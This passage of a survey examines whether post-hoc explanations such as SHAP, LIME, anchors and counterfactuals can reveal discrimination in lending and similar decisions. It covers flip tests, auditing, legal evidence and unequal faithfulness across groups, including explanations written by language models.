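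How much an odd record matters depends on the claim being tested. If a lender says its model does not use sex, a single edit to sex that changes the decision proves the lender wrong, however odd the edited record is. If the lender says men and women with similar finances get the same decisions, an odd record is only weak evidence against that claim. The tester could make the record more realistic by also changing "husband" to "wife", but then the test no longer changes only sex, and someone has to decide which other fields should change with it.

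### SHAP with correlated features

Researchers who use SHAP face the same problem and disagree about how to fill in the features that do not keep the applicant's values. The interventional (or marginal) variant draws them from the background data regardless of the values it keeps, as in the earlier lending calculations. The conditional (or observational) variant uses only values that occur together with the ones it keeps.

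Consider only applicants with an income of 4 at the lender that uses postcodes, and suppose that the groups are the same size. These are the average outputs for the refused applicant, with approval coded as 1:

| Values kept | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Group B | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| South | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Under the interventional variant, the group scores 0 and the postcode −0.5. Under the conditional variant, the group scores −0.15 and the postcode −0.35, although the group is not an input to the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice between the two variants depends on the application.

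According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional variant for almost all purposes, because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional variant for risk management. They object that the interventional one runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, which can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores.

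Both complaints are easy to see if segregation is complete, with all of group A in North and all of group B in South. A lender that uses only the group would then make the same decision about each applicant as a lender that uses only the postcode. Conditional SHAP gives the refused applicant's group and postcode −0.25 each for both lenders, so its values don't distinguish one lender from the other. Interventional SHAP gives −0.5 to the feature the lender uses and 0 to the other. This requires running the model on people from group B who live in North, although no such people exist.

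The interventional variant is better for finding out whether a model uses race, because only the unrealistic combinations can distinguish the two lenders. The conditional score is closer to a matched comparison, but it does not establish that belonging to group B caused the refusal. A newspaper popular in group B could also get a negative conditional score, even if newspapers have no effect on the model's output.

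*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version for tree-based models, use the interventional variant by default. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also studied a variant that draws every missing feature separately, which analysts rated the clearest even though it produces even more impossible combinations. A reader of a SHAP score for race needs to know which variant produced it, because 0 and −0.15 can both be correct for the same decision.

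### Changing race in a text

A résumé usually has no field for race, so testers often change the name. Mossé and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned names to résumés and sent them to employers. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

But names convey more than race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite studies in which Black names triggered beliefs about social class and criminal records. A researcher can treat these beliefs as part of perceiving race and let them vary, or as separate influences and try to hold them constant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this choice often reflects an unstated view about which decisions are discriminatory. A language model may well have learned the same associations from human writing. If changing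 a name reverses the model's decision, an explanation that mentions neither the name nor anything it suggests is incomplete. However, the test does not show whether the model responded to race or to class.

The result can also depend on how the tester signals the attribute. Arcuschin and colleagues varied gender by swapping pronouns, by changing first names, such as "Neil" to "Neila", and by adding phrases such as "male Director". Some versions revealed a hidden influence in a model when others did not. "Neila" is a rare name and "male Director" an odd phrase, so a model might be reacting partly to their strangeness. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model discard concepts whose edits introduced other differences, but unlikely combinations remained, such as an applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

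Language models can also change too much when they rewrite a text. Toker and colleagues note that when a model's output is partly random, changing one detail in the instructions often produces an entirely new story. Asking for the smallest possible edit avoids this, but the model still has to predict what else should change. Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier editing method on breast cancer records, and it produced medically inconsistent records.

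They address this by taking both versions from real data. They pair records that differ in at most two features and turn each one into text with a template, so that the rest of the wording stays the same. This gave them most of their 7,000 pairs, on subjects such as income and heart disease. Using real records avoids impossible patients, and changing two features together can reveal interactions that single changes miss. However, if two people differ in both race and occupation, the tester cannot tell which difference changed the decision. The method is therefore better for measuring how well explanations predict a model's behaviour in general than for isolating the model's use of race.

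Toker and colleagues instead generate the people in LIBERTy from a causal model they write themselves. In their résumé-screening task, gender affects a candidate's quality rating only through factors such as education and work experience. They draw values for all of these, add a persona and a template based on a real personal statement, and have GPT-4o write the text with randomness turned off. To change the candidate's gender, they keep the persona, the template and the background factors, recalculate everything that depends on gender, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They call the result a structural counterfactual. The difference between the explained model's outputs on the two texts is the reference effect, which a faithful explanation should match.

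Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on résumé screening, disease detection and the prediction of workplace violence, using five models. One of their measures, order-faithfulness, is how often an explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes. Explanations based on language-model edits scored 0.49. The best method, which finds the most similar existing text with the other value of the attribute and compares the model's outputs on the two, scored 0.74. In an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews, with edits written by people, language-model edits had beaten this kind of matching. Toker and colleagues think this happened because people and language models both change as little as possible when they edit, so the earlier benchmark mostly measured how well a model imitated human editors.

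They also found that GPT-4o's résumé ratings changed less with race than the causal model implied. Summed over all the ratings, the change was 0.417, compared with the implied 0.636. They suspect that developers trained GPT-4o to be less sensitive to demographic details.

LIBERTy's reference effects, though, are causal counterfactuals, so changing a candidate's gender can also change their education. Suppose a screening model considers only education. Editing the stated gender alone would not change its output, so an explanation that gives gender no weight would be faithful to how the model uses its input. LIBERTy could still score that explanation as wrong, because the accompanying change in education could change the output. Toker and colleagues argue that their causal models need not match the real world, since the aim is to compare explanations with the explained model. That is reasonable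 for comparing methods on a fixed set of changes. But the causal model they wrote determines how a change of gender alters the résumé, so the same explanation of the same screening model could get a different score under a different causal model.

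## How much can be concluded from a local explanation, and who can check it?

A flip test requires access to the model, which a refused applicant does not have. The applicant has only one decision and one explanation, and can only infer from these what the model would do with other applications.

### What an explanation rules out

In the November 2026 version of *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues treat this reasoning as a process of elimination. The user starts with a set of models that the lender might be using. The decision rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. The user can test this by drawing some random inputs and listing every combination of outputs that the remaining models could give for them. The explanation is informative if there is a nonzero probability that this list is shorter than it would be with the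 decision alone.

The lending example is small enough that we can count the possible models. Suppose the applicant knows only that the model takes an income of 3, 4 or 5 and a group, A or B, and either approves or refuses each of the six combinations. There are then 2⁶ = 64 possible models. The applicant, who is in group B and has an income of 4, was refused, which leaves 32. The table shows how many remain after each of three explanations, and what they decide for a group A applicant with the same income.

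| Explanation | Models left | Group A, income 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 16 approve, 16 refuse |
| Anchor: the model refuses everyone in group B with an income of 4 or less | 16 | 8 approve, 8 refuse |
| SHAP: group −0.42, income −0.25 | 2 | Both approve |
| Lender's rule: the model refuses everyone with an income below 5 | 4 | All refuse |

The anchor is true and informative, but it does not help predict the result of a flip test. The SHAP scores do, if the applicant knows that the background data consist of the six cases in equal numbers. Only two models fit these scores, the lender's real model and an odd one that approves group B at an income of 3 but not at 5. Both approve everyone in group A, so an applicant who did the arithmetic could learn that changing the group would reverse the refusal, even though −0.42 is not the size of that effect.

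The lender's rule excludes more models than the anchor does, including the lender's own. Günther and colleagues assume that the explanation is correct, so their definition concerns how much a user could learn from a true explanation and does not protect against a false one.

Real models allow far more than 64 possibilities, and most explanations then rule out nothing useful unless the user already knows the model is fairly simple.

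| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the user knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | The slope is limited and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | The tree has a limited depth |

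An anchor with no exceptions is informative even for very deep trees, because every input in the region it covers gets the same decision. A counterfactual is also informative if it is certain to be the nearest input with the opposite decision, because every closer input must then get the same decision as the applicant. In practice, the programs that search for counterfactuals do not guarantee that they find the nearest one.

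The proof for gradients shows why a true explanation can leave everything open:

1. The user takes 1,000 other applications and imagines any combination of outputs for them.
2. Some differentiable model gives those outputs and also the applicant's known output, though its gradient at the applicant's position may differ from the reported one.
3. None of the 1,000 applications is identical to the applicant's, so a small enough region around the applicant contains none of them.
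4. Bend the model inside that region until its gradient at the applicant's position matches the reported one, and leave the rest of the model alone.
5. The bent model has the reported gradient and still gives all 1,000 outputs.

The gradient therefore cannot exclude any combination the user might imagine. The argument also holds for a million applications, and Günther and colleagues extend it to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more explanations does not help. Step 4 fails if there is a limit on how quickly the slope can change, because a bend at one point would then also change the outputs around it.

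The theorem for SHAP does not directly cover a lender whose model uses a column for race or sex. An applicant's scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. The proof assumes that every feature varies continuously, in which case other applicants almost never share a value, and a deep tree can give them any decisions without changing the scores. A column for race or sex breaks this assumption because many applicants have the same entry.

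The standard is also strict, because an explanation meets it only by ruling out some models with certainty. Trained models are probably rarely as contorted as the ones in these proofs, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether users could rule out models with high probability instead. They suggest sending each explanation with information about how simple or stable the model is. The applicant would then have to trust the lender for that information as well as for the explanation.

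### Attributions and changed inputs

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask a question closer to the flip test, namely whether a reader can tell from a feature's score how the output responds when that feature changes. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the background data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

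Suppose the reader wants to know whether the output falls as income rises. Sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when it does fall, and specificity is the chance of answering no when it rises, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, however the reader interprets the scores:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing does equally well, because someone who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

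When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the model's output minus the background average. If the model approves someone who earns $40,000 with a probability of 0.5, and the background average is 0.3, the score for income is +0.2. The score is the same whether the probability rises or falls with income around $40,000, as long as the background average is still 0.3. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the score whether a higher income would help.

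The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval around its current value, and the background must contain values outside the range the reader is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof could extend to features with more than a few discrete values. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with very different behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but weighted sums do not. So the theorem applies to income and to age, which is a protected attribute, but not to a group that is either A or B.

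It is also a result about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues prove that scores can mislead for typical models too, even very simple ones. They consider the functions axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution, and ask whether the output rises or falls at x = 1. For some choices of background data, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for between a quarter and a half of these functions.

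They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and tested whether someone could use the scores to tell the direction of the effect and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

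Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. If there is a known limit on how quickly the output can change, random trials near the original input will find any sizeable effect with high probability and never raise a false alarm. In their example, a tester changes ten features by up to 5% and needs about 20,000 evaluations to have a more than 90% chance of detecting an output change of more than 1%, if one exists. For a single feature, their formula gives only five evaluations. Testing a group with two values is even easier, because running a deterministic model once with the value switched shows how the switch affects that applicant.

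### An auditor who sees only random cases

Lenders are unlikely to let every applicant run their model. It would be easier for a consumer group to collect decisions and explanations from many applicants and check them against each other. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study an auditor in this position, who sees the decision and explanation for each case in a random sample but cannot choose the cases. The auditor wants to estimate the explainability loss, the share of explanations whose local loss reaches a threshold γ.

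Small regions make this harder, because few of the sampled cases fall inside them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore express the size of the sample in terms of the locality λ, which is the smallest local mass of any explanation. They prove that a sample of n cases can be too small if

n ≤ c / ( ε · λ^(1 − c′ε) )

and that, leaving out constants and logarithms, it is large enough if

n ≥ 1/ε₂² + 1/( λ γ² ε₁² )

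Here ε₂ is the error the auditor will tolerate in the estimated share, ε₁ is the relative leeway around the threshold, ε is the larger of the two, and c and c′ are constants. For small ε, both expressions are roughly proportional to 1/λ, so halving the smallest region about doubles the number of cases.

The sufficient number comes from a simple procedure in which the auditor splits the sample in two, takes each explanation in one half, and counts how often its rule is wrong about cases from the other half that fall within its region. The lower limit is a worst-case result, meaning that for any auditing method that uses fewer cases, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. These explanations can be as simple as anchors, which give one decision for a whole range of feature values, so a simple format does not make explanations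 easy to check. An auditor may need fewer cases with a particular lender.

In the example with three nested spheres, a fairly accurate linear explanation covers at most 1 case in 19,683 with 10 features and about 1 in 1.2 billion with 20. If a lender with 10 features received 100,000 applications a year, an auditor who saw all of them could expect one explanation to cover at most about five. With 20 features, the auditor would need more than a billion applications to expect one.

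Lending data do not lie on spheres, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that anchors can be practical to audit on tables with few features. For example, the rule for the farm worker in the census data covered thousands of people. Refusal letters are harder to audit because they usually state no region, so the auditor first has to decide which other applicants each reason applies to.

A successful audit could still miss discrimination, for example if a lender explained each group's decisions with a separate, accurate rule. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a third party needs more access to the model.

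### An auditor who can choose the cases

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, consider an auditor who sends chosen inputs to the model's owner and receives a decision and an explanation for each. To find out whether the model is sensitive to a feature, the auditor can send random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, which is a series of flip tests. If a share ε of all such pairs get different decisions, the chance that n random pairs include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a model that treats 1% of pairs differently, 299 pairs are enough for a 95% chance:

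1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.95

This number does not depend on how many features the model has or how small the regions of its explanations are.

Honest explanations can further reduce the work of checking whether a model uses race. If the model is a weighted sum with a cut-off, and the owner returns the nearest input with the opposite decision, one query is enough. The shortest route to the cut-off changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the returned input differs in race exactly when race has a nonzero weight. But the returned input may have a race value such as 0.3, which no applicant has. A program that returned only realistic applicants would not give the same guarantee.

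Anchors may save nothing in the worst case, though they roughly halved the number of queries in an experiment on the Adult data. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path of questions that led to each decision. They trained trees on the Adult data and on data about credit default, and counted the queries needed to discover that a tree used sex. These are averages over 1,000 runs:

| Data | Tree depth | Queries with decision paths | Queries with random pairs |
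|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 9 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult | 15 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default | 9 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default | 15 | 54 | 905 |

The savings are large, but a decision path is part of the tree's own computation, so it is faithful by construction. The result therefore supports readable models at least as much as it supports post-hoc explanations.

If the model's owner might lie, an auditor can't rely on an anchor's stated precision without checking it. Checking it to within an amount Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, whereas random pairs can detect a sensitivity of Δ with about 1/Δ. If Δ is 1%, that is roughly 10,000 compared with 100. Yadav and colleagues conclude that an auditor who suspects dishonesty should test pairs and not use the anchors.

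Direct testing leaves several things unchecked. The lender could answer the auditor with one model and decide real applications with another, and the auditor could not tell from the answers alone. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the queries, but this would help only if someone also confirmed that the lender uses the same model for its customers. An auditor who finds no changed decisions in 299 pairs cannot rule out a rate slightly below 1%, which could still affect nearly 1,000 of 100,000 applicants. Changing only the applicant's group also would not detect discrimination through postcodes.

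### Explanations as legal evidence

Bordt, Finck and colleagues, in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the value of an explanation depends on whether the people giving and receiving it want the same thing. They do when developers debug their own model, but not when a bank explains a refusal to a customer who may contest it. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and any background data, so it can, without inventing anything, select explanations that are hard to contest.

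Their experiments suggest these choices matter a great deal. On data about diabetes patients, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations could differ for a patient who received the same prediction from both. On German credit data, a common type of model allowed more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. Deliberate deception is also possible. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presented classifiers that decided by race but whose LIME and SHAP explanations did not name race.

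Bordt and colleagues examined the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, and its General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people contest certain fully automated decisions. The regulation mentions a right to an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage without the binding force of the articles. They argue that explanations must be true to serve any of the purposes behind such rules, such as helping people contest a decision or do better next time. An examiner has to be able to query the model even to check whether an explanation has anything to do with the decision. An examiner who can do that, they say, should ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination directly.

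This is good advice for finding discrimination, but a regulator might also need to check refusal notices. US lending rules require the reasons in these notices to be accurate, so someone has to compare them with the model. An examiner could do that by collecting the lender's explanation along with each decision and running flip tests on both.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model has no single correct explanation, so even an examiner with the source code could check little beyond consistency. Their argument is convincing for the question of how much race contributed to a refusal, because SHAP and LIME define contribution differently. But if a model does not behave randomly, there is one right answer to whether its decision would change if the group field contained A instead of B. A law that required lenders to give this answer would leave them less room to choose among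 explanations.

Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, consider direct and indirect discrimination under European non-discrimination law. In a summary published under the same title, El-Sharif (2022) writes that post-hoc methods are not designed to compare outcomes between groups. They also cannot show that discrimination is absent, because they only approximate the model and can be unstable.

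Better approximation would not be enough to reveal unequal approval rates, as the lender that uses postcodes shows. If incomes of 3, 4 and 5 are equally common, it approves 87% of group A and 47% of group B. The explanation "your income is below 5 and you live in South" is faithful for the refused applicant but does not reveal that gap. Someone has to compare the approval rates to find it, and a court would then have to decide whether the lender can justify using postcodes.

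### Readable models as an alternative

Rudin would avoid much of this dispute by restricting black boxes. One proposal would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

The proposals depend on Rudin's claim that readable models usually lose little or no accuracy on tables of meaningful features. When Rudin's team tried to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms they tested differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions considerably more than changing the algorithm did. Rudin reports that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. This is one researcher's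 experience, but the proposed ban on black boxes would apply only where someone had found an equally accurate readable model.

With a readable model, people can also do some flip tests by hand. The version of the three-rule rearrest model that Rudin prints uses age, sex and past crimes. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. It therefore predicts rearrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a woman of the same age with no record. Anyone who reads the rules can see that sex made the difference and can argue about whether it should affect the prediction.

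The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear. The weight on race could therefore come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship with age, and COMPAS might not depend on race except through features that correlate with it. The formula is secret, so outsiders cannot read it to settle the question.

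Complexity also leads to data-entry mistakes. If people enter each of the 130 or more COMPAS factors wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. A defendant can check three rules against their own record much more easily.

Rudin acknowledges that readable models can take more computing and expertise to build, and that companies may earn less from a formula that anyone can copy. If applied too broadly, the ban could discourage companies from working on useful problems. Bordt and colleagues, who are sympathetic to readable models, add that they know of no research on how such models fare when the owner has an interest in misleading people. For example, a lender with several equally accurate readable models might choose the one that relies on postcodes. An applicant could see the rule, but would need to know where each group lives to recognise the problem.

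### The case for using explanations in debugging

Most of these critics accept post-hoc explanations as an aid to developers and researchers. Günther and colleagues call them a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code. El-Sharif recommends them for designing and developing models, though not as the only evidence of fairness. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI (2025), finds them useful for research and improving models, but questions whether official assessments and consumer protection can rely on them.

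A developer can treat an explanation as a suggestion and then test it. If LIME gives a large weight to race, the developer can change race and rerun the model. If the explanation was wrong, the developer loses some time. Rudin, who opposes relying on explanations for high-stakes decisions, describes a neural network that read X-rays partly by picking up the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine. Rudin says even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this problem.

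Even researchers with no reason to mislead anyone can draw unsupported conclusions from an explanation if nobody tests it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. A score of zero does not in general support that conclusion. To find out, the researchers would have had to change the criteria and recompute the results.

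## Are explanations equally faithful for every group?

When a tenth of applicants belong to group A, the lender's income rule agrees with the model 93% of the time but gets the model's decision wrong for two in three people in group A. Such a gap can arise even when nobody is trying to hide anything. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a straight line fitted to a model's decision boundary. The line sorts one group's cases much as the model does but gets many of the other group's cases wrong.

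They measure the problem in two ways:

gap from average = overall agreement rate − agreement rate for the worst-served group

gap between groups = average difference in agreement rate over all pairs of groups, ignoring signs

Here are both gaps, in percentage points, for the income rule:

| Share of applicants in group A | Overall agreement | Gap from average | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
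| 10% | 93% | 60 | 67 |
| 50% | 67% | 33 | 67 |
| 90% | 40% | 7 | 67 |

The rule is equally wrong about group A in every row, but the gap from average shrinks as the group grows, because a larger group counts for more in the average. The gap can therefore be small even when the explanations are bad for most people.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets, without using the protected attribute, and explained the predictions with LIME. These are the gaps in percentage points, with the gap from average first and the gap between groups second:

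| Prediction | Groups compared | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | Two sexes | 0.8 / 2.4 | 6.9 / 20.6 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Five racial groups | 2.0 / 1.5 | 21.4 / 12.2 |
| Patient dies in intensive care | Two sexes | 0.4 / 1.1 | 0.8 / 1.4 |
| Defendant reoffends | Two racial groups | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.9 / 2.4 |

The Adult figures also imply that LIME matched the network less well for men than for women. With only two groups, the gap from average divided by the gap between groups equals the better-served group's share of the population. Here that is about a third, which is the share of women in Adult. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* warns of "double jeopardy", in which the groups most exposed to discriminatory predictions also get the least reliable explanations.

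That may happen in medicine, which this 2026 paper discusses, but Balagopalan and colleagues found that the minority group was not always the worst served.

SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, but this is weak evidence of quality. The study compared each LIME or SHAP explanation with the model only at the input being explained, where SHAP's scores add up to the model's output by design. When the explanations used fewer features, SHAP also had gaps, and LIME's gaps tended to grow.

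Unequal errors can also make a discriminatory model look fair. The lending model approves everyone in group A and a third of group B, but the income rule would approve a third of each, so the rule hides the whole 67-point difference. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that an explanation misstates the difference in approval rates by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. Wrong approvals count as +1 in these averages and wrong refusals as −1, so an explanation can agree with the model equally often in both groups and still misstate the difference. For example, an explanation that wrongly refuses a tenth of group A and wrongly approves a tenth of group B understates group A's advantage by 20 points.

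In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) tested whether the quality of explanations differed by sex or race, using six explanation methods and three datasets. Besides faithfulness, they measured whether explanations were stable, repeatable and short. Of 162 comparisons, 30 showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about eight. The prediction gap on unimportant features differed between groups in 11 of 36 comparisons, and seven of those 11 were for neural networks. Such a difference can arise even when the explanations rank the features equally well for both groups. If a model is more sensitive to every feature for one group, noise will move its output further for that group.

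### Possible causes

One suspected cause is that a group is small, so the model has few examples to learn from. Another is that the model's boundary bends more for one group, which makes a simple explanation fit worse there. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, generated artificial data so that they could vary one property at a time, and explained the resulting models with LIME. These are the largest gaps between groups for neural networks:

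| Property of the data | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|
| One group makes up as little as 5% of the training data | 1.6 |
| The training data cover only part of one group's range | 4.5 |
| A feature affects the outcome differently in each group | 27.6 |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

Group size had little effect on the gap. When the network did not use the group as an input, the gap was about 0.2 points whether the group made up 5% or 50% of the training data.

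The gap of 27.6 points arose when a higher value of one feature made the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other, and the network did not have the group as an input. Adding the group as an input reduced the gap to 5.9 points. Without it, the network has to infer from other features which relationship applies, and this probably makes its decision boundary more curved. Logistic regression, which has a straight boundary, never had a gap above 0.6 points under the same conditions. These results fit the idea that the shape of the boundary affects the gap, although Mhasawade and colleagues did not measure it directly. A small gap does not mean that a model is good, since logistic regression was easy to explain partly because it could not learn the difference between the groups.

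The results on Adult only partly match the simulation. Leaving sex out of the network reduced the gap from 7.8 to 6.7 points instead of raising it. Group size also mattered more for logistic regression. In one version, the gap fell from 3.8 to 1.4 points as men's share of the training data rose from 5% to 50%. So the simulation shows possible causes of a gap, but not which one applies in a particular dataset.

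Another, simpler cause may be that a model gives almost everyone in one group the same answer, so even a crude explanation will match it for that group. Far fewer women than men in the Adult dataset earn over $50,000, which could explain why LIME did better for women. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that such imbalances contribute but did not estimate how much.

Attempts to close the gaps had mixed results. Giving extra weight to cases that LIME's surrogates had got wrong reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups before fitting decision trees mostly did not help. Retraining the law school network to treat racial groups more equally reduced the gap between groups for decision-tree explanations from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but on a measure of how well the tree ranks people, the gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0.

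### Gender gaps in language classifiers

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six attribution methods on five language models, including BERT and GPT-2. Some of the data consisted of pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, and the models had to classify the gender. In other tasks, the models had to detect stereotypes or predict rearrest from COMPAS records converted to text. Four of the seven measures concerned faithfulness, including how far a model's confidence fell when the highest-scoring words were removed.

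Scores for male and female texts differed significantly in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method, measure and training run. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, conventionally considered a small effect. Differences remained common when the researchers trained BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on the balanced sentence pairs, so they conclude that the explanation methods contribute to them.

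That conclusion is uncertain because balanced data do not guarantee that a model treats both genders the same way. A model could detect female words and classify everything else as male. Deleting "she" would then change its answer but deleting "he" would not, so even perfectly faithful explanations would score differently for the two genders. Dhaini and colleagues found that, for a given model, the explanation methods often agreed on which gender got better faithfulness scores. This suggests much of the difference came from the model.

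The results also depended on the measure of faithfulness. On the stereotype task, 71.5% of runs showed a significant difference when the test deleted words, but fewer than 20% did when it only partly masked them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of faithfulness measure is not neutral, and this evidently applies to comparisons between groups too.

### Explanations written by language models

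In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five language models 80 scenarios about hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario came in two versions that differed only in a demographic signal, such as a name. The prompt supplied the decision and asked the model only to justify it, so the study does not test whether explanations are faithful to a model's own decisions.

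All eight of Veldanda's measures, which include length, tone and hedging, differed significantly between versions. But the main test ignored the direction of each difference. Two texts almost always differ in length, so the test could give a significant result even if changing the name affected the wording only at random. When Veldanda took direction into account, 4 of 25 comparisons were significant. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men, and explanations for Muslims contained fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians. No comparison between racial minorities and white people was significant.

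To approximate faithfulness, Veldanda asked each model to justify the opposite decision as well, and measured how much the two explanations differed:

proxy = 1 − similarity of the two explanations

Veldanda describes this measure as a heuristic proxy for faithfulness that has not been validated. A model that can invent good reasons for either decision would score highly. The score would be 0 for a model that wrote "we considered all the evidence" every time. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain equally well for everyone, reduced the differences in score between groups by 78% to 95%. Veldanda cautions that the instructions may simply have made all the explanations equally generic.

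Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used a firmer standard for comparison. They trained random forests without protected attributes on data about credit, employment, school performance and law students. For 100 unfavourable decisions from each dataset, they gave five language models the person's details and the three features with the largest SHAP scores, and asked for an explanation of up to 250 words. They checked whether each explanation gave the right values, order and directions for those features. This tests faithfulness to SHAP, so an explanation can pass this test and still mislead readers about the random forest.

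The researchers ran each case with the protected attributes stated, withheld, or swapped one at a time. If an explanation changes when a woman is relabelled as a man, the label caused the change. Any difference between women's and men's explanations that remains when both have the same label comes from their other feature values.

Most differences in faithfulness came from those other values. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. About 53% of women had this much experience, compared with 26% of men. As a result, the model gave the right direction for the most important feature in only 37% of women's cases, compared with 70% of men's. The same error affected explanations for younger employees, and relabelling those employees as older barely changed the explanations'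 accuracy, from 34% to 32%. The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, made few such errors and had no significant differences in faithfulness between groups.

The protected attribute itself mainly changed the explanations' topics and tone. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of explanations for students in poor health and in 2% of those for other students. Nearly half of these mentions claimed that health affected the outcome, although the random forest did not use it, so those explanations were unsound. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about girls when the researchers relabelled them as boys. Withholding the attributes removed most of these differences but not the errors about experience. Only the two most expensive models, with the attributes withheld, showed no significant differences, and with 100 cases per dataset the study could have missed small ones.

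### What a non-discrimination disclaimer shows

In the law school explanations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer such as "your gender and race played no role in this decision" for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate for those applicants fell to 10%, so the racial label caused most of the difference.

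The disclaimers also left less room for the explanation. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, compared with 28.0% when it did not.

The disclaimer was true in the narrow sense that changing the race or gender in an applicant's record could not change the random forest's prediction, because the model had no input for either. But Claude could not check this. Van den Bulck and colleagues had stated in the prompt that the model did not use protected attributes, and Claude would probably have written the same disclaimer if that statement had been false. The disclaimer therefore adds no evidence about the decision beyond what was in the prompt.

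It also does not rule out discrimination through proxies such as postcodes. The difference between 38% and 12% is not evidence that race affected the random forest's decisions, because it concerns the language model that wrote the explanations.

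## How is a written explanation tested by changing the input?

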